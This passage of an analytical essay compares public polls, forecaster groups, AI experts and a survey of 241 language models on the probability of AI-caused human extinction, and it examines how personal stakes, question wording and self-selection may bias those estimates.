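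The main problem with using superforecasters as a baseline is that groups of skilled forecasters disagree, and the choice of group can reverse the conclusion. The AI experts' estimate of 12% is about 10 points above the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%, which a critic could attribute to careers in AI safety. But it is slightly below the 14% given by Samotsvety's less engaged members, which another critic could attribute to the experts' ties to the industry. The Samotsvety figure is a poor baseline because it comes from only three people, and they answered a different question from the tournament's. Still, a critic who chooses the 2.13% without explaining why is assuming much of the bias they set out to prove.

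Disinterested forecasters can also be wrong. In 2022 the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. Their low estimates are good evidence that people can doubt AI extinction without a financial reason, but the estimates can't show how much owning shares raises or lowers an AI company employee's estimate.

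## Would the public or AI models make a better baseline?

Neither the public nor AI models would clearly make a better baseline than specialists. Very few members of the public work for an AI company or a safety organisation, which might make them more neutral about AI risk, but their answers change so much with the question that they don't provide one figure to compare others with. AI models have even less to protect, since they have no savings, careers or friends, but they learned their answers from human writing, and the companies that trained them have stakes of their own.

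### How worried, or how likely?

Most polls measure worry. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the "possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A smaller YouGov poll in late 2024 found 36%, according to MarketingProfs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

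These figures don't show how likely people think extinction is. A parent who puts the chance at 2% may still be very concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that YouGov's respondents could have been reporting how likely they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 American adults about worry and likelihood separately. It estimated that 28% of the population worried at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects, while 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years.

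Two polls from 2026 come closer to asking about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September, and according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is true only if the "moderate" answers are included, since the two stronger answers total 37%.

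People mention AI much less often when they have to think of the threats themselves. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. An earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory found that 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI without prompting. When YouGov gave British respondents a list of threats in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17% chose AI.

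| What the poll asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned about AI as a threat to human survival? | Americans, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Americans, September 2026 | 63% moderate or higher, 37% significant or higher |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | American voters, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Which of these threats are most likely to cause extinction? | Britons, 2023 | 17% picked AI |
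| What could cause extinction? (no list) | Britons, 2024 | 9% named AI |

The same person could be concerned about AI, think extinction unlikely and leave AI off her list of top issues without contradicting herself. Even people who think extinction likely often don't treat it as urgent. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. AI therefore made the top two for roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on people's political priorities.

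The public's answers also change over time, and the changes don't always follow progress in AI. YouGov's figure fell ten points between 2023 and late 2024, while AI was improving quickly, though differences between the two polls may explain some of the drop. Public First and Quinnipiac polled in the weeks after Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines, so their results may partly reflect the news.

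### Jobs, savings and political loyalties

Members of the public have stakes too. A translator who expects to lose work has a reason to want AI restricted, while someone whose pension fund holds shares in Google or Nvidia has a reason to want it to grow. If stakes strongly influenced people's fears of extinction, we would expect large differences between groups with different interests. The differences that pollsters have published are mostly modest:

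| Groups compared | Answer | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right, by 2024 vote | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% and 17% |
| Left and right, by 2024 vote | Moderate risk or higher | 72% and 61% |
| Democrats and Republicans | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% and 37% |
| People who have worked in technology and all adults | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 43% and 41% |
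| People who say they know a great deal about AI and all adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 49% and 36% |
| Democrats and Republicans, 2023 | AI is the most likely cause of extinction | 3% and 6% |

Democrats seem slightly more worried about AI than Republicans when a poll asks about one danger at a time, but the order reverses when people must choose the most likely cause of extinction. Rethink Priorities found that Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, leaving fewer to choose AI. Its British survey may have had the same problem. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, perhaps because they named climate change less often and had room on their lists for AI. When people choose from a list of threats, their answers therefore partly reflect their loyalties on other issues.

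The comparison of technology workers with other adults comes closest to testing the suspicion that people in the industry play down its dangers. YouGov found that people who had ever worked in technology were about as concerned as everyone else. This is weak evidence, because the question was about any technology, which could include nuclear weapons, and some of these people may have left the industry years ago with no shares in it.

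People who said they knew a great deal about AI were 13 points more concerned than the public as a whole. As with the AI researchers who had thought more about the danger, it is unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first. The group may also be small. If it made up a tenth of the 1,110 respondents, its figure of 49% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

Evidence about jobs is thinner. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are concerned that AI may take jobs, but not whether people whose own jobs are at risk are more afraid of extinction. Even a link between fear of job loss and fear of extinction would prove little, because someone who dislikes AI in general will tend to expect bad outcomes on every question. In the 2023 American poll, Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI was more strongly linked to expecting net harm from it than to expecting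 extinction.

Fear for one's own job can't explain all of the concern about extinction. In the late 2024 poll, 72% of respondents were not concerned about losing their job or working hours to AI, so at most 28% were. Since 36% were concerned about extinction, at least 8% of respondents were concerned about extinction but not about their own work. YouGov also found that after March 2025, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose, while the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell.

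On income, Rethink Priorities found only that people with higher incomes were slightly more likely to say they worried a little about AI instead of not at all. The question was about negative effects in general, so the result doesn't show how income relates to fear of catastrophe.

The evidence doesn't break down estimates of extinction risk by whether respondents own technology shares, whether they use AI at work, or how easily AI could do their jobs. Share ownership matters most of the three because it is the public's nearest equivalent to an engineer's equity. A poll could measure its effect fairly cheaply. If half of the respondents owned technology shares, a sample of about 3,000 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between owners and non-owners. Owners tend to be richer, so the pollster would also have to compare people with similar incomes.

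### The public compared with AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys, one of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and one of 1,013 AI experts that autumn. Pew drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, including two on AI ethics and society, the kind of conference Mitchell had criticised ESPAI for leaving out. Pew asked about jobs, misinformation and AI's overall effects, but the reported results don't include estimates of extinction risk.

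| Statement | Public | All experts | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% | 55% | 63% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 35% | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 24% | 76% | 75% | 80% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% | 60% | 39% |

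The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, and far more of them expected to benefit personally. A stake in AI could make people more hopeful about it, but people who are hopeful about AI are also more likely to make a career of it. University experts expected to benefit almost as often as company experts did, which supports the idea that professors and company researchers share a stake.

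The two groups of experts differed most over how much to trust companies. The gap was 21 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Company experts may have been defending their employers, or they may know more about how those employers behave. People who distrust AI companies are also less likely to join them. The gap on whether AI will be good for the country was only 8 points, barely more than its margin of error.

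Answers to that question differed more by gender than by employer, with 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expecting a positive effect. If, hypothetically, 85% of the company experts and 70% of the university experts were men, that difference alone would produce about half of the 8-point gap between the two groups.

Pew's public survey meets the condition on recruitment better than most surveys of experts do. Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses and sends it surveys on many subjects, so people's views about AI could hardly have influenced whether they joined. In this survey, 91% of the invited panel members took part. But most people refuse or drop out earlier, and the response rate including those losses was only 3%. The experts' response rate was 12%, and Pew had rewritten their invitation to emphasize the topic more, which may have attracted people with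 strong opinions about AI.

### The public's forecast of a smaller disaster

In LEAP, members of the public gave a probability instead of an opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median estimate was 35% for an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. That is half the superforecasters' 70% and well below the experts' 62%. If fear for their jobs had led people to exaggerate every danger from AI, their estimate should have been higher than the experts'. It may have been lower because they knew less about how a cyberattack or software error could cause that much damage.

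The public gives similar probabilities to disasters of very different sizes. In Rethink Priorities' earlier American survey, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%. LEAP's public gave a little over twice that to an event that might kill 50 people. LEAP's experts distinguished much more sharply between small and large disasters, giving 5% to an AI catastrophe by 2050, even assuming rapid progress.

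The two public figures come from different samples and years and have different deadlines, so the comparison is rough. Most people in LEAP's public sample had also taken an active part in earlier research, although the institute weights their answers to match the American population. But the 15% is a doubtful baseline even without the comparison, because the most common answer in that survey was about 1%. The wording experiment with lightning strikes is another reason not to treat such percentages as settled beliefs.

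### An audience that chose to come

A sample of ordinary people is not neutral if they volunteer because of the subject. The audience at the Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an extreme example. Before the talk, the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. This was more than three times the average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 ESPAI.

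Few of these people had an obvious professional interest in the answer. Half worked outside academia, some in fields unrelated to science, and another 13 were retired. The answers of the 25 students, staff and academics did not differ significantly from those of the other 64. If their answers varied as much as those of ESPAI respondents, the comparison had a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could have missed a moderate difference. But both groups had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, which probably matters more than their occupations.

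Answers to another question suggest how much selection could matter. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed by a student association in 2024 agreed with the same statement, as did 70% of 1,001 American voters in a 2023 poll. The undergraduates answered two years earlier than the attendees and were younger than most of them, so selection may not explain the whole 53-point gap between the two groups.

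The wording probably raised the audience's estimates too. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", an instruction ESPAI did not give. They also offered seven ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and the lowest was "under 5%", so respondents could not distinguish 4% from one in a million.

The talk then raised the average to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Newcomers may have no stake in the answer and still adopt the view of the first speaker they hear.

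### Asking the machines

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's question about AI advances. He used a commercial service that gives access to many companies' models, and sent each model the same English prompt five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The prompt asked for a probability, a range around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Almost 97% of the requests got a valid answer, so refusals could hardly have distorted the result the way they might in a survey of researchers.

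| | AI models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23 points |

Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which makes the models look slightly more alike than they are. Based on the variation he reports between runs, single answers would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. Most of the models' answers also gave the same cause, with 88% naming a loss of control over AI.

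Models from Chinese developers gave higher estimates than American ones. Their odds were 1.25 times as high, which would turn a 10% estimate into about 12%. More expensive models also gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) gave 7.0%, while one priced at $16 gave 13.2%. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their answers varied less.

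The expensive models gave the highest estimates, even after Kauk's analysis allowed for differences between developers. We would expect the opposite if companies trained their most valuable products to play down the danger, so the result counts against the simplest version of the profit-protection suspicion. A supporter of the advertising theory could cite the result, but price is also a rough measure of ability. More capable models may reason better about the risk, or they may only reproduce published estimates more accurately.

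### Why 241 models are not 241 witnesses

Language models learn from human writing, including survey results, interviews with executives, and essays by safety researchers and their critics. If people's stakes have biased that writing, the models can pick up the bias. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He concludes that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgment, and that AI systems may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

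Large numbers don't solve this problem when the models share sources. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* models is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is less than 10. Nobody knows the true correlation, because there is no known right answer to compare the models with. But their estimates fall in a narrow range, as we would expect if they had all learned from much the same text.

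Companies choose the text a model learns from, then train it further to behave as they want. They could in principle teach it to put the chance of extinction at 1% or 30%. Although a model has no financial stake in its answer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have an interest in what their products tell customers about extinction. Kauk found no difference between models whose parameters anyone can download and those that companies keep private, but companies train both kinds, so the comparison doesn't rule out their influence.

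A better test would compare the same model's answers before and after its developer's final training. A large change would show that this training strongly affects the estimate, but not whether the company intended it to. Kauk also suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training text to see whether it still gives a similar figure.

Models could also make the human surveys less independent. A researcher who is unsure how to answer the next ESPAI might ask a chatbot, get a figure near 10% that came partly from earlier surveys, and submit it as her own. Later models would then train on the results.
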